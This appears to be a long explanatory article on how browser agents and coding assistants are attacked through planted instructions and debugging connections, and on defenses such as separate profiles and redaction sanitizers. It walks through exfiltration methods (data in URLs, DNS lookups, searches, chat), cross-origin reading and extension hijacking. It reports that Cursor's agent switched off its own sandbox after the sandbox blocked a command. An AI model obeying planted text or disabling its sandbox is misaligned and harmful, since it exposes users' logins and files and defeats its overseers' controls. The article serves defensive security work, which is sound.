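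Suppose lenders can send messages through a payroll site to confirm an employee's income. The server returns each message in the same response as the employee's bank details, although the page shows only the employee's name and payday. A developer asks her agent why the page is failing, and the agent reads the response. If a fake lender has planted an instruction in a message, the agent has both the instruction and the bank details in its context. It could send the details out by opening a web address that contains them. Reading network traffic therefore exposes an agent to more private data and more text from outsiders, some of which the user never sees.

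Removing any one premise stops the theft of account data, but the attacker may still be able to do other harm.

| What changes | How to achieve it | What a planted instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads no outsiders' text | Open only pages where outsiders can't write | Nothing, because it never reaches the agent |
| The agent never obeys planted text | Train a model that always tells instructions from data | Nothing, though the agent may still overshare |
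| The agent can't read private data | Use a browser profile with no logins | Distort the agent's answer, or steal what the user typed in the conversation |
| The agent can't send data out | Block every route by which data could leave | Distort the answer, or cause damage inside the user's accounts |

Each change is difficult or makes the agent less useful. Many trusted sites display text from strangers, such as reviews, comments and messages. No company has shown that its model will always ignore planted text. A profile without logins protects accounts well, but the agent then can't return a purchase or debug a page behind a login. Blocking every route by which data could leave is also hard, because a browser sends data whenever it opens a page.

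An attacker who wants to use a login rather than copy data needs the agent to do less. In Hossen's experiment, the agent only had to follow the planted note and click a button on a service that accepted the user's session. Blocking requests to unknown sites wouldn't have prevented this if the user already trusted the service.

### Why an attacker often needs no token

The security company Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and published its results in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones, meaning areas that data shouldn't cross between without a check:

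- the conversation and the agent's other local data
- outside servers, mainly those of the model's provider
- the sites the user visits, each of which holds its own private data
- the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages

The company then names four kinds of violation by the direction in which data crosses these boundaries.

| Violation | Where the data goes | What Trail of Bits demonstrated |
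|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the conversation | A PDF made the agent give false information, such as that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon |
| CTX_IN | From the user's sites into the conversation | The agent read the user's name on a site where the user was logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the conversation into the user's sites | The agent logged the user in to an account that belonged to the attacker |
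| CTX_OUT | From the conversation to the internet | The agent put part of the conversation in a web address and opened it |

INJECTION covers the premises about reading and obeying an outsider's text, CTX_IN covers access to private data, and CTX_OUT covers sending it. REV_CTX_IN covers a danger that the four premises leave out, in which the attacker changes the user's browser instead of taking data from it. A user who doesn't notice she is in the attacker's account may type private information into it.

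In the attack that combines INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT, the attacker never handles a cookie or a token:

1. The user is logged in to a service and asks the agent to summarize a page that the attacker wrote.
2. Text on the page leads the agent to open the service before it answers.
3. The browser attaches the user's cookie to the request, and the service returns her personal page.
4. The agent reads her name on that page and puts it in a web address.
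5. The agent tries to open the address, and the attacker learns the name from the attempt.

The attack works because the browsers Trail of Bits examined automatically send the user's cookies with the agent's requests. Protections against copied cookies, such as `HttpOnly`, hidden headers and Device Bound Session Credentials, therefore don't stop it. `SameSite` probably makes no difference if the agent opens the service directly, because the browser then treats the visit much as if the user had typed the address.

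A token is still useful to an attacker, who can use it from another computer after the agent has finished and read far more than fits in one web address. If the agent's tools return full headers, an attacker could plant an instruction to send the session cookie instead of the name. Hiding tokens limits how much an attacker gains and for how long, but the attacker can still steal whatever the agent can read.

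Limiting an agent to a list of approved sites may not stop it from leaking data. Before a browser opens an address, it normally looks up the site's name in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). Trail of Bits had the agent add stolen data to the name of an approved site. The resulting address didn't exist, but anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read the data in it. The researchers also sent data out through Google searches by combining it with rare search terms that an attacker can monitor.

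In one attack, the researchers sent a user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent collected the names of contacts or pieces of other conversations. It could then send them to the attacker's site or, if it had a tool for using the page, through Instagram's own chat. Extending the same-origin policy to agents, Trail of Bits' main long-term proposal, can't stop the agent from sending Instagram data through Instagram's chat, because the policy separates one site from another.

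Trail of Bits didn't name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, and it published no success rates. The attacks worked in real browsers, but the results don't show how often they would work today. The company also found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. After using a planted instruction, an attacker could therefore also attack the browser itself by ordinary means.

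### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, named the seven products they tested in January and February 2026. They assumed that planted instructions sometimes work and asked whether the browser would still keep one origin's data from reaching another.

Their main test used two pages about the fictional Alice. The outer page stated that she likes cats, and a page from another domain, embedded in a frame, stated that she likes horses. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice likes, and an answer that included horses showed that the agent had read across origins. They also tested whether agents could read other open tabs and type into a page.

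| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
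| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The four products that read the frame could also type, so they could obtain another site's data and send it out. Copilot could read tabs from other origins without asking, but it apparently could not type what it read into an attacker's form.

Firefox's design keeps framed content from the model. When the user clicks a button to summarize a page, Firefox writes a prompt containing only the text of the outer page and shows it to the user. Planted text therefore can't make the model reveal the frame's contents. Outside its agent mode, Atlas sometimes included framed text in early tests but not in the later ones, which suggests that its limit may have come from the model's training.

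In the complete attack on Atlas, the agent copied a framed page into the attacker's form. The attack also worked in reverse, so a hostile frame could take data from the page around it. The University of Washington compares this to an advertisement on an email site stealing information from the user's messages.

This reverse attack is probably the greater danger on real sites, because the attacker only needs to place an advertisement on the email site, which the user has opened herself and where her login works normally. When the attacker's page contains the frame instead, the framing and cookie settings of most modern sites keep private data out of it.

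The stolen data could also include text the user has typed but not submitted, even a masked password if the agent is Claude or Atlas in agent mode.

The experiment's weak point is its evidence that agents would follow a planted instruction. In a separate test, the researchers told each agent to take any action specified on a page, which contained an instruction to fill in two fields. Atlas in agent mode filled them in, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. A real victim wouldn't normally tell an agent to obey the page, so the test shows little about how Atlas would respond to hidden text during an ordinary task. For the other three products, the researchers found the conditions for an attack but no instruction that worked.

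The researchers also tested Claude with an instruction, placed in a frame, to change the outer page. Claude asked the user whether to follow it and, after the user agreed, ran a script that added a harmless line to the outer page. If a planted instruction got past this check, a hostile frame could change a form on the page around it, for example by replacing the account number for a payment.

Some products could also carry false information from one site to another without any planted instruction. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed animals from several pages it had read earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how a fake bank page might exploit this memory. The agent might recognize the page as a fraud at the time, but later give the user the phone number from that page as the bank's.

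Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings, and OpenAI declined the report. Anthropic and Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper appeared. Mozilla's response is unclear, because the paper lists Firefox among the vendors that hadn't replied, while Roesner and Kohlbrenner's April 2026 web page lists it both as not having replied and as having declined. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers, whereas the web page advises caution.

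OpenAI has since retired Atlas, the only product on which the researchers completed an attack, and Anthropic now describes checks before consequential actions. These changes don't show that the problem is solved. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June LayerX tricked six agentic browsers and extensions into sending a user's login credentials to an attacker.

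At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity Labs presented attacks on AI browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) lists stolen data and compromised accounts among the results. Some of the attacks were "zero-click", meaning the user didn't have to click on anything.

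### EMBRACE and the browsers inside coding assistants

Many coding assistants now contain a small browser that the agent can use to preview a web application or read documentation. On October 29, 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers under the name EMBRACE, short for an embedded browser that people trust like a real one.

Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, explains the findings through three rules that ordinary browsers enforce. A web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Each vendor had relaxed its browser's restrictions to make the agent more useful, and in each product one of the three rules failed. The table shows the status as of October 30 and draws mainly on Cornelißen (2026), *Eingebaute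 Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*.

| Tool | What the flaw allowed | Position on October 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run a program on the computer | Fixed on October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could show a false address to the user and the agent | Fixed on October 13 |
| OpenAI Codex | A local page could read any file and send it out | Not fixed; OpenAI said it was working on a solution |
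| Microsoft VS Code | The same | Not fixed; Microsoft rejected the report |
| Claude Desktop | The same | No announced fix; Anthropic rejected this report but accepted another company's |

In the attack on Cursor, a web page showed the developer a harmless-looking setup button and passed a hidden command to the agent. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer approved it by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can do, blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. In the test, the command only opened the calculator, but a real attacker could have started any program with the developer's rights. Whether the attack works depends on the model.

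The false address in Copilot could also allow a different kind of theft. A hostile page could appear to be GitHub's login page, and the agent would receive the same false address. An agent that checked the address before helping the user sign in would find nothing wrong.

In the other three tools, the theft works without the model obeying hidden instructions. A developer downloads a project that looks like a financial report and asks the assistant to set it up. The assistant follows the project's setup notes and offers a link to a page in the project folder. When the developer clicks the link, a script on the page reads files from the computer and sends them to the attacker. On the test machine, it collected server login keys, software publishing tokens, and files containing passwords and other settings.

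VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to limit local pages to the project folder, but they applied the limit only to the page itself, not to background scripts the page could start. Codex had no such limit.

These files would have been open even if the model had resisted every planted instruction, because an ordinary script read them. The flaw also makes the copies on a developer's disk more dangerous, because a script that can read any file could in principle find a session cookie in a Claude Code transcript from weeks earlier.

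Microsoft and Anthropic rejected Forever Security's reports because the developer must first confirm in a prompt that she trusts the project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, thinks the prompt "provides zero protection to the user." He told Zorz that an assistant is unusable without that confirmation, so everyone gives it.

The vendors' actions support much of Forever Security's account, although the company sells monitoring for AI agents and benefits when such flaws attract attention. Cursor and GitHub fixed their flaws, OpenAI acknowledged the problem in Codex, and Anthropic accepted a matching report that Noma Security filed a day after Forever Security's. Cornelißen advises developers to sign in to accounts in their regular browser instead of the embedded one, and to look through an unfamiliar project before asking an agent to set it up.

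### How well the defenses work

Companies defend browser agents mainly by training the model to ignore planted instructions, adding classifiers that look for such instructions or review the agent's actions, and asking the user to confirm sensitive steps.

Anthropic published results in November 2025 that help separate the effects of training from those of the added safeguards. Its simulated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and adapted its attacks between attempts. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded.

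| Model | Model alone | With the earlier safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than the smaller models even without safeguards. The earlier safeguards did little to increase its resistance, but the improved ones stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that the earlier ones missed.

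Later models did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, agent safety improved most in resistance to planted instructions. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these rates may not apply to the agent a user has now.

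These results are the defenders' best evidence. A fall from 1.4% to zero in about a year would be rapid progress, although the two tests may not be directly comparable. Defenders could add that an agent needn't be perfect to be safer than its user, since people also fall for fraudulent messages. But an instruction that works on one copy of an agent may work on every customer's copy, while a person who is tricked affects mainly her own accounts.

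The browser tests are also Anthropic's own, and other companies have given their customers less information. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported tests of planted instructions only in connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and only with known attacks. Google had not published how often such attacks succeed against Gemini 3. An agent without a published rate isn't necessarily more vulnerable, but its users can't judge the risk from the company's documents.

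An attack's success rate can also vary greatly with the setting and the number of attempts, so the rate for one attempt can mislead when the attacker can try again. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.6 is an older model, and this test covered computer use in general, not browser use specifically.

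Asking the user for confirmation can stop an action after the model has been misled. OpenAI uses confirmations for sending messages and making payments (Nolan, 2025). It also warned that hidden content can more easily influence an agent that has wide latitude, even with safeguards in place. In the University of Washington tests, requests for confirmation often blocked the researchers' simple attempts.

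However, Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people overlook warnings and tire of repeated prompts. The attack on Cursor needed only a single keypress. Requiring confirmation before messages and payments also does little to stop an agent from leaking data by opening a web address, because this looks like ordinary browsing.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's deeper objection is that browser agents replace a rule enforced by the browser with protection that is only probable. The same-origin policy blocks a script from reading another site's data, however the attacker writes it. Once an agent can read both sites, the separation between them is only as strong as the model's resistance to planted text, and even a very good model can fail.

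### What a low rate means over thousands of tasks

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of tasks, times the share that encounter a planted instruction, times the share of those instructions that work. If a company runs 10,000 browser tasks a month and one in 1,000 encounters a planted instruction, the agent faces 10 attacks a month. At a success rate of 1.4%, the company should expect 0.14 successful attacks a month, or between one and two a year.

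The next table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds, assuming the attacks succeed or fail independently. For *n* attacks, each with success rate *p*, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attacks the agent meets | At a success rate of 1.4% | At a success rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 1% |
| 100 | 76% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Either rate might be acceptable to a person who uses an agent for a few errands a week, because she may never encounter a planted instruction. A company whose agent reads every incoming support message is more exposed, because an attacker can easily send it a thousand messages. Even if each message had only a 0.1% chance of working, at least one success would be more likely than not.

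Seeing no successful attacks in the 129 scenarios of the Opus 5 test doesn't remove this concern. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeated attempts within each scenario make the result stronger than this calculation suggests. But real attackers don't choose their methods at random, and they can look for one that the testers didn't think of.

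Real attack attempts aren't independent either. If each attempt in the Opus 4.6 test had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 79% after eight attempts. It took about 200, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and in others almost every attack failed. An average success rate of 1% may likewise come from 99 instructions that never work and one that works nearly every time. An attacker can find that one by testing on his own copy of the product, then use only it against other people.

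The harm from a successful planted instruction depends on what the agent can reach at that moment. If the payroll company's agent is checking public tax tables in a browser with no logins, the instruction might produce a wrong figure. If the agent has an administrator's session open, the instruction could expose every employee's bank details.

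## Who can use the debugging connection, and which logins it reaches

An agent that works through the DevTools Protocol can use the logins in the browser profile it connects to. Other programs on the computer may also be able to use the connection without tricking the agent, depending on how it is opened.

### A port with no password

A developer can start Chrome with a remote debugging port open, which is a numbered entry point where an automation program can connect and send commands. A member of the Chrome team, writing in a personal capacity in *When your user is an AI agent*, explains that the debugging protocol requires no password, key or token. The connection address contains a long random identifier, but it isn't secret because Chrome gives it to any program that requests it at the same port. The protocol's designers built it for developers' tools and assumed that whoever connected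 was trustworthy.

If the payroll developer opens a debugging port for her coding agent, a game or code package already on her machine can connect to the same port, list her tabs, run scripts in any of them and request every cookie, including the `HttpOnly` ones. Chrome DevTools warns that any application on the machine can control the browser this way, and advises users to avoid sensitive sites while the port is open.

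The debugging port may be even easier to reach than the agent's transcript, because file permissions don't apply to the port. On a shared machine, a program running in another user's account could probably connect too.

By default, Google's MCP server starts Chrome itself and doesn't need an open port. It appears to communicate with Chrome through a pipe, a private channel between two programs. The Chrome DevTools team recommends the port mainly for agents that run in a sandbox and can't start Chrome themselves.

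### Version 136 closes the port to the everyday profile

Chrome's first restriction was meant to stop account thieves, not browser agents. In 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which makes it hard for other programs on a Windows computer to decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) reports that this kind of account theft then fell substantially, but more attackers began using remote debugging, which let them get the cookies from Chrome already decrypted.

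Since version 136, Chrome has refused to open a debugging port or pipe at startup if it is using its default data directory, the folder that holds the user's everyday profiles. Developers have to name a different folder, for which Chrome uses a different encryption key. A thief who restarts Chrome with the port open therefore now gets a browser with none of the user's logins. The rule applies on Windows, Linux and macOS, according to Google's release notes for businesses.

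The rule depends only on where the profile is stored, so it doesn't protect logins kept in a custom folder. *Javascript Debugger*, a help page from the programming-tools maker JetBrains, suggests saving preferred Chrome data in a custom folder and debugging with that, for developers who miss their extensions and settings when Chrome opens for debugging. If a developer then signs in to her email and the payroll site using that profile, an open port exposes those logins much as it would have before version 136. The same applies to logins in Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser for automated tests, which kept the old behavior.

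### Version 144 lets an agent in with the user's approval

The version 136 rule left developers without a simple way to show an agent a page where they had already signed in. Auto-connect gives them one by letting an agent attach to a running browser once the user has turned on remote debugging. Google first described it as part of Chrome 145, but its later documents list version 144. Chrome shows an approval dialog at every connection to prevent misuse by malicious programs. The dialog has no "allow all" option, and an approval ends when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts.

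When the developer clicks Allow so that the agent can look at the page with the blank payday, the server gains access to every open window of the developer's browser profile. Chrome for Developers states that the agent can reach all data in the profile, including cookies and both kinds of browser storage. If the developer's personal email is open in another window, the agent can read it. Closing that window first doesn't help much, because the browser keeps the login and the agent can open the site again.

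A user with several active profiles should also check which one the agent has reached. The server connects to the profile Chrome treats as the default, which may be her personal one rather than her work one.

The dialog mainly helps by preventing malware from using this route silently. It gives less protection if a malicious program requests a connection just when the developer expects a request from her agent, since she may approve the wrong one. The dialog also doesn't let her limit the approval to one site or tab.

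### Why Google has resisted lasting approvals

Developers have asked Google to let an approval remain valid after a restart. According to *When your user is an AI agent*, the Chrome team replied that it knew of no simple way to do this without making the user's data easily accessible to any program on the machine. The team was discussing a "remember my choice" checkbox, a setting that approves connections in advance, and a stored token. None had shipped when the post appeared.

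All three proposals would require Chrome to recognize the approved tool the next time it connected, but programs in the same user account can usually read the same files and change the same settings. Malware could copy a stored token, or start Chrome with the advance approval already on. The checkbox would need a way to tell the approved tool from an impostor, and the protocol doesn't provide one.

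The restriction seems reasonable for an everyday profile, even though people tire of repeated prompts, because one wrong approval exposes every account. A developer who wants an agent to work unattended can give it a separate profile. If the server itself starts the browser with that profile, no dialog appears.

### Ways to limit which logins the agent reaches

| Method | Logins the agent can reach | Main weakness |
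|---|---|---|
| Temporary profile | Those the user makes during the task | She has to sign in every time |
| Separate persistent profile | Those made in that profile since its creation | Logins build up |
| Test account | An invented user's | It can't do tasks in the user's own accounts |
| Separate machine | Those in the browser on that machine | It takes more work to set up, and other people may share it |
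| Allowed or blocked sites | Those at sites the list permits | Other programs may be able to bypass the list |

Google's server can create a temporary profile and delete it when the browser closes. This suits tasks that need no login or only one. But signing in may fail, because some sites refuse logins from a browser that software controls. Logging out before closing the browser is also safer, because deleting the profile doesn't end the session on the site's server.

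By default, the server uses a persistent profile, which is easy to mistake for a temporary one because it starts out empty. According to Chrome DevTools, the server doesn't clear this profile between runs, and all instances of the server share it. Suppose the developer signs in to the payroll company's administration page on Monday so an agent can fix it. On Thursday she starts another agent to compare prices for a personal project. If Monday's session is still valid, the second agent can open the administration page without a password, and she sees no dialog because the server started the browser. Using a separate profile folder for each project would prevent this.

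Test accounts limit the harm a leaked login can do, though they don't reduce the number of logins exposed. The payroll company could create a fictional employee with a fictional bank account, so a leaked cookie would expose no real data. This works best for developers, who can usually create accounts on the site they are building. The test account needs limited rights, because a test administrator on the live system could still open real employees' records. A test account also won't help with debugging if the payday is blank only for one real employee.

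Running the agent on a separate machine, physical or virtual, keeps it away from the developer's files and everyday browser. Malware on the developer's laptop also can't reach a debugging port on the other machine unless she forwards the connection. But if several people's tasks share one browser there, each agent may reach the other people's logins. For shared environments, *When your user is an AI agent* recommends giving each agent a separate Chrome process and data directory.

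Developers can undo this separation by accident. Chrome DevTools describes how an agent inside a sandbox can connect to a Chrome browser outside it. The sandbox then still protects the computer's files, but not the logins in that browser.

Site patterns are rules about which web addresses the agent may use. An allowlist is usually safer than a blocklist because it also keeps the agent out of sites the developer didn't think to block. If she permits only the payroll site, the agent can't open her bank's site, even if she forgot that the profile was logged in there. The same post calls this kind of filtering a "confirmed feature" of Google's server and attributes it to demand from companies, but Chrome DevTools' list of settings for the server includes no such option. Users should check that their version has one before relying on it.

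Even a strict allowlist doesn't block instructions that a stranger has planted on a permitted site. If the MCP server enforces the list, the list also restricts only what the agent does through that server. Another program connected to the same browser, or a script the agent runs from the command line, bypasses the list by sending commands straight to Chrome. An allowlist therefore works better in a profile with few logins than as the only protection for an everyday profile.

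### Why browser contexts are not a security boundary

A browser context is a partition inside one running browser, similar to an incognito window. Each context has its own cookies and local storage, so two contexts can be logged in to the same site as different users. Google added contexts to its server for that purpose. A developer testing a chat application, for example, can have an agent send a message as one user and read it as the other.

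Putting a user's own login in one browser context and the agent in another does not protect the login from the program that controls the browser. Contexts only separate websites' data from each other. A page in the agent's context can't read the user's cookies, but any program connected through the DevTools Protocol can list the pages in every context and attach to any of them. *When your user is an AI agent* cites Puppeteer's documentation, which confirms that contexts share one process and one connection.

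With separate data directories, Chrome runs as two processes with different files and encryption keys, and a debugging connection to one gives no access to the other. The post's claim that nothing in the debugging session can read the user's real profile is slightly overstated. It is true of the connection itself, but both sets of files normally belong to the same user account, so a coding agent with a command line can also open the everyday profile's folder. Encryption may still prevent it from reading the cookies there.

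### Attackers who are already on the computer or in the browser

Chrome's restrictions are weaker against an attacker who already controls part of the user's system. *Return of the Cookie Monster* (Gomez, 2026) demonstrates this for Chrome and Edge on Windows. Gomez works for SpecterOps, which simulates attacks to test its clients' security. The technique enables the debugging connection in a browser that is already running. The version 136 rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies when Chrome starts. The attacker can then copy cookies, collect saved passwords and use the victim's open sessions, even those bound to the device.

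The Hacker News' *Chrome DevTools Technique Enables Authenticated Session Hijacking in Live Windows Browsers* (2026) points out that the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer, with enough access to alter the browser's process. The technique exploits no flaw in either browser, so Google and Microsoft have no specific bug to fix. Gomez suggests that defenders watch for programs that tamper with a running browser. He also says that cookie protections have made ordinary theft harder.

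BragJack, which Forever Security published in September 2026, instead requires the attacker's extension to be already running in the victim's browser. Extensions can often change web pages, but Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that browsers are supposed to stop them from controlling more powerful browser components. A built-in AI assistant is one such component, and it accepts commands from a web page run by its vendor. Forever Security's extension used two common extension permissions to interfere with that page and send the assistant its own commands.

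The results in the table come from The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026).

| Product | What the extension could do | Official severity score, out of 10 | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files, leak the browser profile, take screenshots, and turn on the camera and microphone | 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read local files, leak the browser profile and history, and take screenshots | None | $7,000 |
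| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | None | $600 |

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings for the other three products have no official vulnerability record and come from Forever Security's account, although the rewards suggest the vendors took them seriously. The Hacker News describes all five as demonstrations, not attacks seen in the wild.

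An agent that the extension controls can use whatever logins the profile has. Chrome installs extensions separately in each profile, so a user can reduce this risk by giving the agent a profile with no other extensions.

Other attackers have needed less access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a flaw called ShadowPrompt in Claude's extension, which an attacker could exploit from an invisible frame without any click or permission prompt. The victim apparently only had to visit a page containing the frame. The extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and one of them hosted a flawed third-party component. Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt. It also partly fixed another flaw, ClaudeBleed, but researchers bypassed that fix within a day.

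The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that users should assume an attacker will eventually take over the agent, and should limit in advance what the agent can do. These cases support that advice because the patches closed only particular routes to the assistant, and an attacker who found another could still use every login in the profile.

### Is this worse than giving an agent a terminal?

Many coding agents already have a terminal, where they can run almost any command the user could. *When your user is an AI agent* describes the risk of a local browser connection as comparable to that of terminal access. It argues that an agent with a terminal could read Chrome's cookie file anyway, and that developers already accept similar risks when they install code packages that run their own scripts.

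Gomez found that code running on a Windows computer can reach a live browser without the user opening a port, which supports part of this argument. A terminal can also do things that a browser connection normally can't, such as deleting a project or installing a program that runs at startup. If an attacker has full control of an agent with an unrestricted terminal, the browser connection may add little to the worst case.

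The cookie file is a less convincing example. On Windows, a program that copies the file still has to get past App-Bound Encryption. Harris reports that attackers turned to remote debugging after Google introduced this protection. They would have had little reason to do so if the file had remained as easy to read as before.

The comparison also leaves out accidental exposure. An agent with a terminal probably won't copy a session cookie while fixing a blank payday, because it would have to find and decrypt it first. With a debugging connection, the cookie can appear in an ordinary tool result when the agent inspects the failing request.

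How much access the connection adds also depends on what the agent can already reach through the terminal. If the developer runs the agent in a container with only the project's files, its commands can't reach her email or her employer's payroll system. Attaching the same agent to her everyday browser would give it access to both. The connection adds even more for someone who uses a browser agent to return purchases and has never given it a terminal.

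The post limits its comparison to local development, where one person watches one agent, and doesn't claim that the risk is negligible. It also suggests thinking of the connection as screen sharing with a trusted colleague. This analogy helps in deciding when to disconnect, but it understates what the agent receives, because a colleague sees only the shared windows and can't copy the session cookie.

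## Hiding response bodies, headers and other secrets from the agent

A separate profile limits which logins an agent can use, but some tasks need a particular login. If the payday is blank for only one real employee, the payroll developer has to let her agent work on that employee's page. She can still control how much of the page's traffic the agent reads.

Redaction means removing or masking sensitive values before a tool result reaches the model. The DevTools Protocol doesn't do this, because it gives a connected program full access. *When your user is an AI agent* argues that the defenses therefore have to be in the software around the protocol.

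### Eight rules applied to the payroll page

Suppose a tool returns every address, header and body. Each row of the table adds one rule to that tool and changes nothing else.

| Rule | What the agent still sees | Faults it can still find |
|---|---|---|
| No network tools | The page itself and the console | Errors that the site's scripts print |
| Request list only | Each status and full address, including record number 4182 and the signed payslip link | An expired login, a server failure or a missing request |
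| Header values masked | The addresses and bodies, including the bank account number and the renewed token | Nearly all, including a renamed field |
| Bodies withheld | The addresses and headers, including the cookie and the bearer token | Those the request list shows, and a missing cookie |
| Bodies reduced to field names and types | The addresses and headers, and the fact that the record has a bank account field | The same, and a renamed field |
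| Query removed from addresses | The headers and bodies, and the payslip's path without its signature | Nearly all, but not an expired payslip link |
| Only the payday field allowed from bodies | The addresses and headers, and the payday if the response has one | A wrong payday, or a missing field but not its new name |
| Placeholders for credentials | Everything except the password | All, including a fault in the login form |

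The payslip link is in an address, the cookie is in a header and the bank account number is in a body, so no single rule protects all of them. The developer could mask header values, remove queries from addresses and reduce bodies to field names and types. The agent could then still find most of the faults, but it would also learn the record number, which is in the path of both addresses.

Field names and types don't help the agent find a fault in a value. If the server sends 31 November as the payday, the agent sees only that the field contains text. Letting the agent read that one field's value solves the problem and exposes little, because the page is supposed to show the payday anyway.

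Some tools for recording traffic already apply rules like these. Currents, a company that sells testing software, describes a Playwright option that leaves response bodies out of a recording. According to Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default*, when a developer exports a HAR file, the kind of recording that Okta's customers uploaded, Chrome leaves out the `Cookie`, `Set-Cookie` and `Authorization` headers unless the developer turns on a setting for sensitive data. The renewed token in the payroll response would apparently remain, since it is in a body.

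Google's server for agents does the opposite and returns headers unmasked by default, even though its results normally go straight to a model provider. An exported file stays on the developer's computer until she sends it to someone.

Chrome's developer tools date from a time when only developers read their output. Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Frontend Security Policy & Threat Model* excludes the display of cookies, tokens and authentication headers from the threats it covers, calling it "legitimate data exposure". That is reasonable when the data appears on the developer's own screen, but much less so when it goes to another company.

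### A sanitizing procedure

The developer can combine several rules in a sanitizer, a small program that receives each tool result and gives the agent a reduced version. It could work as follows:

1. Write down what the task needs. For a blank payday, that is each request's method, site, path and status, the names of the fields in the response, and the value of `payday`.
2. Start with an empty result and copy only those facts into it, instead of starting with the full result and deleting secrets.
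3. Cut each address at the question mark, and replace record numbers in the path with labels.
4. If the fault might involve the login, report each cookie's name, attributes and expiry date, and whether the browser sent it. Put a label in place of the value.
5. Report the name and type of every field in a body. Add the value only if the field is on the permitted list and the value has the expected form, such as a date.
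6. If the program can't parse a body, report only its format and size.
7. Test the sanitizer on an account full of invented secrets, then search the agent's transcript for them.

For the employee request, the agent might receive this:

```
GET payroll.example/api/employee/[id A]    status 200
cookie "session": sent, value B, HttpOnly, expires in 9 days
authorization: bearer token sent, value C
body: name (text), next_pay_date (text), bank_account (text),
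      home_address (text), access_token (text)
```

This is enough to find the fault. The page's script looks for `payday`, but the server now calls the field `next_pay_date`. The sanitizer withholds the date itself because the new name isn't on the permitted list, but the agent doesn't need the date.

A value should keep the same label throughout a task. If the server issues a new cookie and the page keeps sending "value B", the agent can tell that the page is using the old cookie without seeing either cookie's value.

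The labels should also be arbitrary. Programmers sometimes instead use a hash, a code computed from the value, but this protects short values poorly. There are only a million possible six-digit employee numbers, so anyone who knows the hashing method can compute every hash and look for a match.

Field names can contain private data too. For example, a site might store messages in a record that uses each sender's email address as a field name. A sanitizer that hid every unfamiliar name would prevent that leak, but it would also hide `next_pay_date`, the clue the developer needs. She has to use what she knows about the site to decide whether to hide unfamiliar names.

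### Why lists of forbidden patterns miss secrets

Many filters remove from the full result whatever matches a list of known patterns, such as the prefix a company puts on its access keys. This needs less preparation, since the programmer doesn't have to know what the task requires. It also works on free text such as console messages, which have no fields to choose from.

A developer is more likely to notice an omission from a permitted list than from a forbidden one. If she leaves a useful field off the permitted list, the agent lacks that information, and she will probably notice and add the field. A pattern missing from the forbidden list lets the secret reach the model while the agent works normally, so she has no reason to look for a mistake.

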